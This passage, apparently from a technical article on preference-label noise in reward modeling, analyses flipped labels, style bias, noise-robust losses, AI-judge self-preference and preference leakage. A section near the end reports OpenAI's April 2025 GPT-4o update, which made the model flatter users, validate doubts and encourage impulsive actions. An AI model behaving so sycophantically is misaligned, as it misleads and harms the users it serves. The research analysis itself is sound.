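Flipping a fraction $e$ of the labels multiplies small reward gaps by $1-2e$ and caps large ones. With 20% flips, even a far better answer is preferred in at most 80% of the labels, which corresponds to a gap of 1.39.

If all reward gaps shrank by the same factor, little would change. Best-of-n would pick the same answer. In reinforcement learning, multiplying every reward by 0.6 has the same effect as raising the penalty $\tau$ by two-thirds, which the developer can offset by lowering $\tau$.

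The ceiling on large gaps can also reverse the order of two answers. Suppose answers A, B, C and D have true scores of 5, 4, 0 and 2, and annotators compare only A with C, B with D, and D with C. With 20% of labels flipped, the fitted scores put A 1.36 points above C but B 1.97 points above C (about 0.99 for each of the two gaps between them), so B ranks above A. More labels on the same three pairs would not correct this. If annotators compared every pair equally often, the order would stay correct, because the Bradley-Terry model would then rank answers by their number of wins, and flips shrink all differences in wins by the same factor.

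Flips also increase the number of labels a developer needs. On a near-tie, they shrink the better answer's lead to $1-2e$ times its size but hardly change the random variation in the votes, so the number of labels needed to detect the lead grows by a factor of $1/(1-2e)^2$. A 20% flip rate therefore requires 2.8 times as many labels, and a 40% rate requires 25 times as many. Many datasets have only one label per pair, so the errors must average out across similar pairs, which the reward model scores with the same parameters.

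### Errors that favour a feature

Now suppose the labels reward an irrelevant feature of style as well as quality, and the reward model has learned the score

$$r = q + 0.5\,s,$$

where $q$ is quality and $s$ is style. Assume that among answers to the same prompt, the two are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. For this kind of setting, Landesberg gives a simple formula. Picking the highest-scoring of n answers raises quality by the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, multiplied by the correlation between score and quality. The same formula works for style.

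The expected maximum for 64 answers is about 2.34. The score has a variance of 1.25, so its correlation with quality is $1/\sqrt{1.25}$, or 0.89, and its correlation with style is 0.45. The table compares this score with one in which a random error of the same size replaces style.

| What the score measures | Gain in quality | Gain in style |
|---|---|---|
| Quality alone | 2.34 | 0 |
| Quality plus half a unit of random error | 2.09 | 0 |
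| Quality plus half a unit of style | 2.09 | 1.05 |

The two flawed scores reduce quality by the same amount, but only the last one pushes the output towards a style. An accuracy test wouldn't distinguish them, because each ranks the worse answer higher on about 15% of pairs.

If the random error came from flipped labels, a larger dataset would bring the gain in quality closer to 2.34 but would not remove the preference for style.

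Reinforcement learning has the same problem. Under these assumptions, the policy that best balances reward against the penalty $\tau$ raises average quality by $1/\tau$ and average style by $0.5/\tau$, so every two units of quality gained come with one unit of style. The real ratio may well be worse, because a policy can probably learn to sound confident more easily than to be right. But the reward model's mistake does less harm if better answers also tend to have the favoured style.

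### Training on labels with added noise

Experiments with deliberately corrupted labels mostly test random error. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on HelpSteer2, where a label can take seven values, from a strong preference for one answer, through a tie, to a strong preference for the other. Their method learns what gap between the two answers' scores corresponds to each value. For one model, built on Llama 3.1 8B, they replaced some labels with random ones and measured the model's accuracy on RewardBench and RM-Bench, two collections of answer pairs in which the better answer is known.

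A random label names the wrong winner only three times in seven, and the second column of the table allows for this.

| Labels replaced | Expected reversals | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

The reward model still learned a good deal when half or even three-quarters of its labels were random, as the formula for random flips predicts. The first drop in accuracy, from 84.3% to 80.4%, may partly be chance. In a second test, Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels up or down by one level, which never reverses the preference. RewardBench accuracy varied between 80.8% and 84.6%, and was highest when they moved every label. About half of the first drop came from the reasoning questions, where scores also varied most in the second test.

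Afsharrad and colleagues call the one-level moves systematic noise, but each label was equally likely to move in either direction. Neither test shows what happens when errors favour longer or more confident answers.

How much random label noise a model tolerates depends on the data. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO and two related methods on two sets of statements that test for particular attitudes, flipping up to half the labels. Accuracy held up at higher flip rates on the set where the statements the model should accept were far from those it should reject in its internal representation (a distance of 18.3). On the other set, where they were much closer (5.1), accuracy soon fell almost linearly as the flip rate rose. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated the statements better and was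 more robust to flipped labels, while a smaller model did worse on both measures.

In Im and Li's theory, when the two kinds of statement are hard to separate, the data needed to keep errors low grows at least as fast as $1/(1-2e)^2$, the same factor as in the calculation for near-ties. But each of their datasets had only one distinction to learn, so every label helped teach it. Helpfulness involves many distinctions, and some appear in only a few pairs, so labeling errors on those have less chance to average out.

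### A loss that allows for flips

If a developer knows how often labels flip, the loss can take this into account. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, propose the loss

$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(\Delta) + a}{\exp(\Delta) + 1}, \qquad a = \frac{e}{1-e},$$

where $\Delta$ is the winning answer's score minus the losing answer's. Multiplying the fraction by $1-e$ turns it into $(1-e)\,\sigma(\Delta) + e\,(1-\sigma(\Delta))$, which is the probability of the observed label after random flips. Apart from a constant, then, this is the ordinary comparison loss applied to labels that sometimes flip. With $e = 0$ it is exactly the ordinary loss.

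The correction lets the reward model treat some labels as mistakes. Suppose it scores A 3 points above B, but a label favours B. Under the ordinary loss, the label pushes the model to close the gap with a strength of 0.95, out of a maximum of 1. With a flip rate of 20%, the corrected loss reduces this to 0.12.

Wang and colleagues tested the loss on Anthropic's data for helpful dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts. They flipped 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels, on top of any errors already in the data. The reward model then picked the best of 20 answers, and GPT-5 compared this answer with the policy's default output. The table gives the win rates.

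| Reward model and task | Loss | No added flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, dialogue | Ordinary | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| | Corrected | 81.4% | 78.9% | 72.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, summaries | Ordinary | 79.4% | 76.4% | 69.1% |
| | Corrected | 82.8% | 83.2% | 77.5% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, dialogue | Ordinary | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% |
| | Corrected | 67.6% | 61.8% | 58.2% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, summaries | Ordinary | 81.3% | 76.2% | 63.3% |
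| | Corrected | 81.5% | 80.0% | 71.6% |

With the ordinary loss, flipping 20% of the labels lowered performance by only two to eight percentage points, and flipping 40% lowered it by 10 to 20. With 40% flipped, the answers that the smaller Qwen model chose on dialogue lost to the default output more often than they won. Random flips below 50% don't reverse the average label, so the model had probably fitted individual wrong labels because it had too little data for the correct ones to outweigh them.

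Flipped labels did similar damage to policies trained directly with DPO. For Llama on dialogue, the win rate fell from 85.4% to 69.8% with 40% added flips, while that of a corrected version of DPO fell only from 90.8% to 85.6%. The corrected version also won more often without added flips, which Wang and colleagues attribute to errors already in the data. But the new loss also stops the model from fitting any outlying label too closely, which could help even with clean data. GPT-5 was the only judge, so some of the extra wins could come from features that its judgments favor.

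The developer has to supply the flip rate, because it can't be determined from the labels alone. If 80% of the labels on a pair favour A, the annotators may all prefer A but choose B by mistake 20% of the time, or 20% of them may prefer B. Wang and colleagues treat the rate as a setting to tune. They prove that overestimating it is safe, so a developer could choose a rate high enough for even the noisiest prompts.

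However, the proof assumes that every pair has one certain winner. Suppose there are no slips at all, and 60 people in 100 really prefer A. A developer who assumes a flip rate of 40% will get an estimate of

$$\frac{0.6 - 0.4}{1 - 2 \times 0.4} = 1,$$

and the reward model will learn that everyone prefers A. The correction is appropriate if the minority votes are slips, but it erases real disagreement.

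Repeated judgements can give only a rough estimate of the flip rate, because a judge with a weak preference can change verdicts in the same way as a judge with a firm preference who makes random mistakes.

### Noise in public datasets

Estimates of how many labels are wrong vary widely. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, report these rates for five public datasets:

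| Dataset | Who gave the labels | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

These figures come from Cleanlab, a program that flags doubtful labels by comparing them with a classifier's predictions. Nobody re-annotated the data, so a flag can mean that either the label or the classifier is wrong. If two labels are equally common, a classifier that has learned nothing will disagree with the given label on about half the examples, so the 47.8% for SHP may mostly reflect how hard its labels are to predict.

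The three datasets with low rates contain scores for individual answers, whereas HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two answers people preferred. Pan and colleagues' method scores each answer separately, so a good answer that lost to an excellent one could look mislabelled. The low rates don't prove that the labels are good either, because a classifier can learn a consistent bias and then fail to flag the biased labels.

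Pan and colleagues also argue that the error rate depends on the prompt, since annotators make more mistakes on complex or ambiguous requests. They build this into their theory but don't measure it. If they are right, an average rate can be misleading. Suppose annotators get 10% of labels wrong on most prompts, but on a tenth of prompts a confident false answer misleads them 70% of the time. The average error rate is 16%, well below 50%. But on the misleading prompts, an answer that should win 88% of the time gets 35% of the labels, and the reward model learns the wrong order.

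One remedy is to compare each label with the reward model's predictions for similar answers and leave out the labels that fit those predictions worst. In tests with 20% of labels flipped, this considerably improved the reward model. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the model explained 77% of the variation in clean test labels, compared with 64% after ordinary training.

The policies improved less. Pan and colleagues used the reward models to train two policies and had DeepSeek-V3 judge whether their answers to harmful requests were safe:

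| Policy and test | Ordinary reward model | Filtered labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, HarmBench | 72.7% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, FFT | 21.7% | 26.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, DAN | 65.8% | 68.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, HarmBench | 95.3% | 96.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, FFT | 78.4% | 82.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, DAN | 78.2% | 79.5% |

Training lasted only 20 steps, so the policies trained with the two reward models had little time to diverge. The judge counted a refusal as safe, and the requests were all harmful, so the results don't show whether the policies also refused harmless requests more often. The filter may also discard the views of people with unusual but stable preferences as errors, because these people will often disagree with the labels on similar answers.

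### Reward models on split pairs

Standard training handles disagreement poorly. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models give two answers similar scores when people disagree about which is better. They trained models based on Llama 3 8B on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, then tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset.

One model learned to predict HelpSteer2's combined ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5. These are the average gaps between its scores for the two answers:

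| Human verdict on the pair | Average score gap |
|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 1.57 |
| Strong preferences on both sides | 1.34 |
| Any split | 1.22 |
| Agreed on a tie | 0.86 |

The reward model scored the two responses in a pair almost as far apart when annotators disagreed about which was better as when they agreed. Training on every annotator's label, instead of one combined label per pair, made the scores less extreme overall but did not help the models tell the two kinds of pair apart.

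Some of this decisiveness is justified. A pair counts as split even when three of four people prefer A, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to those votes should give A a 75% chance of winning. On MultiPref pairs with an agreed winner, the model trained on majority labels gave that winner an average chance of 79%, so a correct score for a three-to-one split would look much like a typical score for an agreed pair. The 1.34 for pairs with strong preferences on both sides is better evidence of a problem, since it is larger than the average for all split pairs.

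A single score can't represent this kind of disagreement, so Zhang and colleagues trained models that predict a distribution of scores for each answer. In one version, each answer has a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the gap between two answers follows a normal distribution:

$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu_A - \mu_B,\; \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\right).$$

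The correlation $\rho$ accounts for people's tendency to score similar answers alike. A score gap of up to 0.5 points counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training adjusts the distributions until these categories are about as common as they are in the annotators' labels.

For example, two pairs might both have an average gap of zero. If the gap's standard deviation is 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of people will call the answers a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that only 20% will call them a tie and 45% will have a significant preference, split evenly between the two answers. An ordinary reward model would give both pairs a gap of zero.

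Zhang and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well a model detects splits. AUROC is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen split pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed pair, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | MultiPref: detecting splits | MultiPref: accuracy | HelpSteer2: detecting splits | HelpSteer2: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 66.3% | 0.482 | 68.3% |
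| Mean and spread | 0.615 | 66.4% | 0.582 | 68.4% |
| Distribution over five ratings | – | – | 0.648 | 65.9% |

The best distributional model beat the best of the standard models trained on the same data by about 0.16 on each dataset, with no loss of accuracy on MultiPref. The standard models and two much larger public reward models did slightly worse than guessing. The distributional model's scores of 0.615 and 0.648 are still modest. A developer could use such a model to decide which pairs to show to more people, but automatically deleting the pairs it flags would also remove many on which people agree.

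A wide predicted spread also doesn't show whether people have opposite tastes or answered at random.

### Choosing among answers to one prompt

In Landesberg's audit of best-of-n, GPT-5 took the place of the reward model. It captured only 21% of the possible gain from choosing among four answers, despite an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. Landesberg calls this share recovery:

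$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{score of the judge's pick} - \text{score of a random pick}}{\text{score of the best answer} - \text{score of a random pick}}.$$

All three terms use average reference scores. The dataset came with a score from 0 to 1 for each answer, which Landesberg takes as given while accepting that it is only a proxy for quality. These scores should not be read as human votes. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), an earlier paper, also used about 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts and five policies, with an "oracle" that cost 16 times as much as the judge. If the reference scores come from that work, they may be the ratings of a more expensive model.

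Other judges did better than GPT-5 when tested on a sample of 500 prompts. Recovery was 69.4% for GPT-5.2, 47.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 23.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5.2 may have led because it judges better, or because a closely related model produced the reference scores.

Landesberg sees ties as a major cause of GPT-5's poor result. GPT-5 gave both answers the same rating in 67% of pairs. On 99% of prompts, at least two answers tied for the top score, so the final choice was partly random.

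But breaking the ties isn't enough. Without ties, recovery in Landesberg's simple model equals the correlation within prompts. For GPT-5 that correlation was 0.27, so recovery would be 27%, only six points higher. In a simulation, rounding a judge's scores to 20 levels lowered recovery from 57.6% to 54.9%. When GPT-5 rated each answer five times on 500 prompts, averaging the ratings cut ties for first place from 99% to 29%, but the share of correct picks rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. GPT-5 seems to have missed many differences between answers when it saw them one at a time, and finer scores can't fix that.

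On 7,000 pairs of answers, GPT-5's comparisons captured 61.2% of the possible gain from choosing the better answer, while its ratings captured 21.1%. In 500 of the pairs, one answer was deliberately bad, which raises both figures, but the ratings and comparisons covered the same pairs.

The advantage did not carry over to a full test with four answers, in which the judge compared all six pairs:

| Judge | Prompts | Recovery from ratings | Recovery from comparisons |
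|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

The comparisons did worse here despite using more than twice as many tokens. In a larger test on 3,741 prompts, they did better than ratings (51.3% against 20.7%), but almost none of those prompts had all six comparisons. GPT-5's 79.8% is also nearly four times its result in the main audit, so these small tests don't reliably show how much a developer would gain. The results are good evidence that comparisons help GPT-5 choose between two answers, but it's unclear whether they help it choose among four.

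### Better discrimination against a stronger bias

Tripathi and colleagues, by contrast, found an advantage for ratings. Adding an irrelevant feature to the losing answer reversed about 35% of comparisons but only 9% of ratings. Comparisons may therefore reflect both real quality and irrelevant style more than ratings do.

The best-of-n formula shows how to weigh the two. Suppose ratings have a correlation of 0.21 with quality and none with style, while comparisons have correlations of 0.61 with quality and 0.30 with style. The 0.21 and 0.61 are Landesberg's recovery rates on pairs, and the 0.30 is invented. With four answers, the expected maximum is 1.03, so ratings would raise quality by 0.22 standard deviations, while comparisons would raise quality by 0.63 and style by 0.31. The developer should choose comparisons unless one unit of extra style does more harm than about 1.3 units of quality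 do good.

That trade-off is more acceptable for best-of-n than for training. Best-of-n can only choose among answers the policy has already written, which limits how much style it can add. A policy trained on the same verdicts can learn to write answers that are more assertive than any of those, and may gain far more style than quality.

The 61.2% may also overstate how well comparisons recover quality. If a confident tone raises the reference scores, some of the recovered "quality" is style. Researchers could test this directly by making the weaker answers in Landesberg's pairs more assertive, keeping their original reference scores, and measuring recovery again in both formats. If comparisons kept their lead, they would be the safer choice for selection.

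## Whether the ranking of trained models depends on the evaluator

A developer who has trained two policies in different ways usually keeps the one with the higher win rate. If ratings and comparisons reward different things, that choice may depend on the evaluation format. In 2023, Bansal and colleagues found that a policy based on comparisons had a clear lead when people compared answers, but not when people rated them. They call this evaluation inconsistency.

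### Best-of-64 in two formats

The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. They used each reward model to select the best of 64 answers by Alpaca-7B, the base model, to each of 553 new prompts. Crowd workers then judged the selected answers against those of DaVinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. Some workers compared the two answers, while others rated answers one at a time. A policy earned one point for a win and half a point for a tie.

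| Policy | Win rate, human comparisons | Gain over base model, human comparisons | Gain over base model, human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 33.9% | – | – |
| Best-of-64, trained on ratings | 39.2% | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |
| Best-of-64, trained on comparisons | 45.1% | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |

Using either reward model improved on the base model in both evaluation formats, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's labels were useful despite their inconsistency. The policy trained on comparisons beat the one trained on ratings by 5.9 points when humans compared responses, but trailed it by 0.7 points when humans rated them.

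With 553 prompts, the standard error of the difference between the two policies is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.392 \times 0.608 + 0.451 \times 0.549}{553}} \approx 0.030,$$

or three percentage points. The 5.9-point lead is about two standard errors, which is borderline evidence of a real difference. The 0.7-point lead is a quarter of one standard error, so it could easily be chance. People's ratings therefore didn't reverse the order of the policies. They just failed to show the advantage that people's comparisons had shown.

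Even that change between formats is uncertain. The gap changed by 6.6 points, with a standard error of about 4.2 points if the errors in all four win rates were independent. Both policies answered the same prompts, so comparing their results prompt by prompt could be more precise.

Ties also make ratings less sensitive. Each tie gives both sides half a point, which pulls win rates towards 50% and shrinks the gaps between policies. In a later test with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the evaluator, the base model's win rate was 36.9% under comparisons and 41.9% under ratings. Some of the 5.9-point lead might therefore have disappeared under ratings even if people had preferred the same policy in both formats.

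### Three variations on the experiment

Bansal and colleagues repeated the evaluation with three changes. First, they fine-tuned Alpaca-7B on about 5,000 answers that the reward models had selected, instead of selecting new answers for each prompt. They then replaced the reward models with versions of RoBERTa-Large, a much smaller language model. Finally, they converted the ratings into comparisons before training, so that both reward models used the same loss. The table shows by how many percentage points each policy led when the evaluation format matched its training data.

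| Test | Lead of comparison-trained policy under comparisons | Lead of rating-trained policy under ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Original test, human evaluators | 5.9 | 0.7 |
| Policy fine-tuned on selected answers | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| RoBERTa reward models | 3.4 | 5.7 |
| RoBERTa, ratings converted to comparisons | 2.3 | 4.0 |

In all eight comparisons, the policy whose training format matched the evaluation is ahead. The leads after fine-tuning are well within the margin of error. The RoBERTa test gives the best evidence of a true reversal, because the gap moved by 9.1 points, or about 2.2 standard errors. The last test makes it less likely that the difference between the two losses explains the result. But the eight comparisons are far from independent, since the tests share prompts, reference answers and training labels, and the two RoBERTa tests share a policy.

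GPT-3.5-Turbo was also the evaluator in the fine-tuning and RoBERTa tests, and probably in the last one. A policy selected to win GPT-3.5-Turbo's comparisons should do well when GPT-3.5-Turbo compares answers, whether or not its answers are better. The original test avoids this problem because people judged the answers.

The human result has two plausible explanations. Human ratings may have been too coarse to register a real improvement, as GPT-5's ratings were in Landesberg's study, in which case a developer should trust the comparisons. Or the comparison-trained policy may have picked answers with features that sway comparisons more than ratings, such as the assertive tone that Tripathi and colleagues tested, in which case the developer shouldn't trust the comparisons. Win rates can't distinguish these explanations, but counting factual errors in the selected answers would help.

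In later work, comparisons were not always the better format for evaluation. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) checked AI judges' rankings of released models against the votes in Chatbot Arena. On one set of questions, comparisons by OpenAI's models cost more than ratings but matched the human ranking no better.

### Whether AI judges and people order models alike

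In AlpacaFarm, a 2023 system that simulated human feedback with language models, training methods ranked almost the same as they did under human feedback. This early evidence that the evaluator matters little is reassuring for someone choosing between methods that differ widely in quality, but the models involved are now very old.

A more recent test of training methods, *PolyAlign* (2026), is less reassuring. It compares ways to train a model to write as a particular group of people would. Two AI judges, a Llama model and a Qwen model, generally rated models fine-tuned on example answers above the base model and one trained with DPO. But they disagreed about HDPO, a method that preserves the variety within a group's answers. The Llama judge scored it close to the fine-tuned models, while the Qwen judge scored it much lower for usefulness and faithfulness to the group. One possible reason,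 according to *PolyAlign*, is that AI judges favour answers that resemble a single reference or the familiar style of an AI assistant. A developer with only the Qwen judge might have abandoned the method.

Studies of released models offer more data, although the models differ in many ways besides their training labels. In *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) had users submit data-analysis tasks and choose between two complete reports without knowing which models had written them. The researchers then had three AI judges choose between the same reports in 500 of these contests, and ranked the 12 models separately by each judge's choices and by the users' votes.

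| Judge | Agreement with individual votes | Rank correlation with users |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.2% | 0.64 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 66.6% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.2% | 0.46 |

The three judges agreed with users about equally often, but their rankings matched the users' ranking to quite different degrees. Some of the mismatch is probably noise, because each model appeared in only about 83 of the 500 contests and its win rate therefore has a standard error of around five percentage points. Sun and colleagues had another 1,538 user votes, and ranking the models on those too would have shown how closely the rankings from two sets of human votes agree.

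Users and judges favoured different kinds of report, and noise doesn't explain the difference. Users picked the report with more figures 69.7% of the time, compared with an average of 56.7% for the judges. The judges were more likely than users to pick the report whose author had used more software tools (67.9% against 60.6%). In one contest about survival analysis, the user preferred the report with stronger charts, but all three judges chose the other one. Two of them explained that it handled incomplete observations properly and did not treat a non-significant difference as proof that two groups were the same.

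The judges may have been right in that case. In 37 contests, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. They chose the more correct report 68% to 78% of the time, while users chose it 41% of the time. However, the judges had decided which report was more correct, so this doesn't prove that users preferred errors. Developers could reasonably use different rankings depending on whether they want sound statistics or reports that clients like.

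The best result for AI judges is much higher, a rank correlation of 0.967 with human votes on hard prompts. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports this figure for Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions with an AI judge. The correlation covers a wide range of models, so it is weaker evidence of how well AI judges and humans would agree on two versions of the same policy that differ only in their training labels.

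### When the judge also supplied the training data

Many developers train models on answers or labels from a strong language model, then use that same strong model, or a related one, to judge the trained models. Li and colleagues tested whether this inflates the trained models' results, a problem they call preference leakage.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B served as teachers, each answering the same 30,000 prompts. A separate copy of a small model, the "student", was then fine-tuned on each teacher's answers. The students started from models without instruction training, so that they had not already learned from another AI model's answers. The teachers then judged the students in pairs on two benchmarks.

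For students $i$ and $j$, let $w_{ii}$ be the win rate that student $i$ gets from its own teacher, and $\bar w_i$ the average of the win rates it gets from the two teachers. The leakage score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{w_{ii} - \bar w_i}{\bar w_i} + \frac{w_{jj} - \bar w_j}{\bar w_j}\right].$$

Suppose each teacher gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other student 40%. Each student's average is 50%, so the score is (60 − 50)/50, or 20%. These are the scores averaged over both benchmarks:

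| Teachers and judges | Student: Mistral 7B | Student: Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

If the two students were otherwise equal, a score of 23.6% would mean that each won about 62% of contests when its own teacher was the judge and 38% when the other teacher was, so the choice of judge would determine which student won more often.

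The near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama don't prove that these judges are impartial. In a head-to-head comparison, one student's win is the other's loss, so both halves of the formula measure the same disagreement between two judges. If GPT-4o and Llama both favored the style that both of their students had learned, the score would still be zero. For the same reason, a high score can't show which judge is biased.

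The effect weakened as the judge became less closely related to the teacher. For Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when closely related models replaced the teachers as judges, and to 2.8% with older, more distantly related models from the same families. This supports the researchers' explanation better than the main result does, although the replacement judges also differed in ability.

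Much of the effect seems to come from style. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their stylistic habits, the score for one pair of teachers fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier trying to identify which of three students wrote an answer was right 82% of the time. A judge may therefore favour a familiar style without being able to identify its source.

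The amount of leakage also depends on the training method. Most of these tests used students that imitated a teacher's answers. When the teachers only labelled pairs of answers for DPO, the score was 5.2%, less than a quarter as high. That figure is more relevant to preference feedback and is still large enough to matter in close contests. Two equal students would each win about 52.6% of the time under their own teacher and 47.4% under the other, so the two judges would favour different students, with a gap similar to the one in the 2023 best-of-64 experiment.

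### Judges that prefer their own answers

An AI judge may also favour its own answers, which isn't necessarily bias, because those answers may be better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers and found that much of the self-preference of stronger models was justified. Harmful self-preference, where a judge prefers its own wrong answer, persisted mainly on questions that the judge couldn't answer correctly.

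But a judge that cannot solve a problem may be poor at spotting anyone's mistakes on it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore added a control. For each question that the judge had got wrong, they measured

$$P(\text{judge picks its own wrong answer}) - P(\text{judge picks another model's wrong answer}),$$

with the same competing answer in both cases. On one set of multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 65.4%. After subtracting the control, 23.3 points remained. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the figure fell from 35.5% to 0.3.

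On average, the control removed 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, and about half of the earlier results remained statistically significant. The average understates the problem for some judges, because it includes models that were less likely to pick their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers. Most of the judges date from 2024 or earlier.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 somewhat newer models on pairs of answers that GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored as almost equal. They measured how often each judge picked its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted a baseline, the rate at which it picked a designated answer when neither was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did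 so 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%. Of the 20 models, eight significantly favoured their own answers and nine favoured other models' answers, also significantly.

Subtracting the baseline can't remove general preferences about style, although the researchers argue that it does. Either answer in a baseline pair can be the designated one, so the baseline is on average half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent. A judge that prefers and writes long answers would still appear to favour itself. The result remains nearly as worrying for evaluating trained policies, because a policy trained on a judge's output may acquire the same style.

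Judges can still favor their own outputs when the evaluation is broken into specific yes-or-no criteria. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. They compared each judge's scores with the majority view of five large models and adjusted for how lenient the judge was overall. GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points too high out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B 10.9 points too high. The two Llama judges showed no strong preference for their own family. The majority view is an imperfect standard, so some of GPT-5's extra points could reflect good answers that the five models undervalued.

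Pombal and colleagues found that, for instructions a program could check, such as avoiding commas, self-preference was much worse in comparisons than in ratings or yes-or-no checks. A panel of five judges from different families reduced self-preference but did not remove it. A developer can reduce the risk further by choosing an evaluator unrelated to the model that supplied the training labels and checking that evaluator against a sample of human judgements. Li and colleagues adjusted GPT-4's scores using a separate set of examples, which reduced its excess errors in favour of related models from 17.8 to 7.3 percentage points.

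### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Training and evaluation can share a bias even when all the judgements come from people. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and explained the decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

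The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Before the launch, the company had several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations on fixed sets of tests | Generally good |
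| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Expert testers | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Launch tests for sycophancy | None existed |

The test results were favourable, but some experts were uneasy about the update. OpenAI launched it because users had responded well, and later called that decision wrong.

The user trial was not an independent check on the new reward signal, because both relied at least partly on user approval. OpenAI's trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which answers users choose, and how much they use the model. If users reward agreement, a model trained partly on their approval will become more agreeable and then do well in these trials.

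The case is weaker evidence that developers should always trust expert testers over users. OpenAI wrote its account after the outcome was known and gave no figures. The testers hadn't explicitly identified sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over such concerns, even when user trials look good, and to test specifically for sycophancy. The sycophancy test is probably the more dependable safeguard, because it measures whether the model agrees with users when it shouldn't, regardless of whether they like the answer.

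## When a benchmark result can be trusted

Most people who choose a language model never see its training labels or its developer's internal tests, so they rely on published scores. Many of those scores come from preference feedback. How inconsistent feedback affects a score depends on the kind of benchmark.

| Benchmark | Examples | Errors that mostly average out | Errors that stay in the result |
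|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard of human votes | Arena | Careless votes and individual tastes | Tastes that most voters share |
| Models' answers scored by an AI judge | Arena-Hard, WildBench | Random changes of verdict, and position bias if the judge sees both orders | The judge's preference for a style or for related models |
| Test of judges or reward models | RewardBench, Preference Proxy Evaluations | Random slips in the reference labels | Features that sway both people and judges |

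Random errors shrink the measured gaps between models, just as flipped labels shrink the gaps in a reward model's scores. If an AI judge reverses 20% of its verdicts at random, a model with a true win rate of 70% gets 62%. The same happens when judges are tested. If 10% of the reference labels were wrong at random, a perfect judge would score only 90%, a judge that is right on 90% of pairs would score 82%, and one right on 80% would score 74%.

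Adding more pairs to a test doesn't remove a bias that people and judges share. This limits what developers can learn from Preference Proxy Evaluations, which Arena introduced to show whether a judge or reward model is a good enough stand-in for human preference.

### How Arena turns votes into ranks

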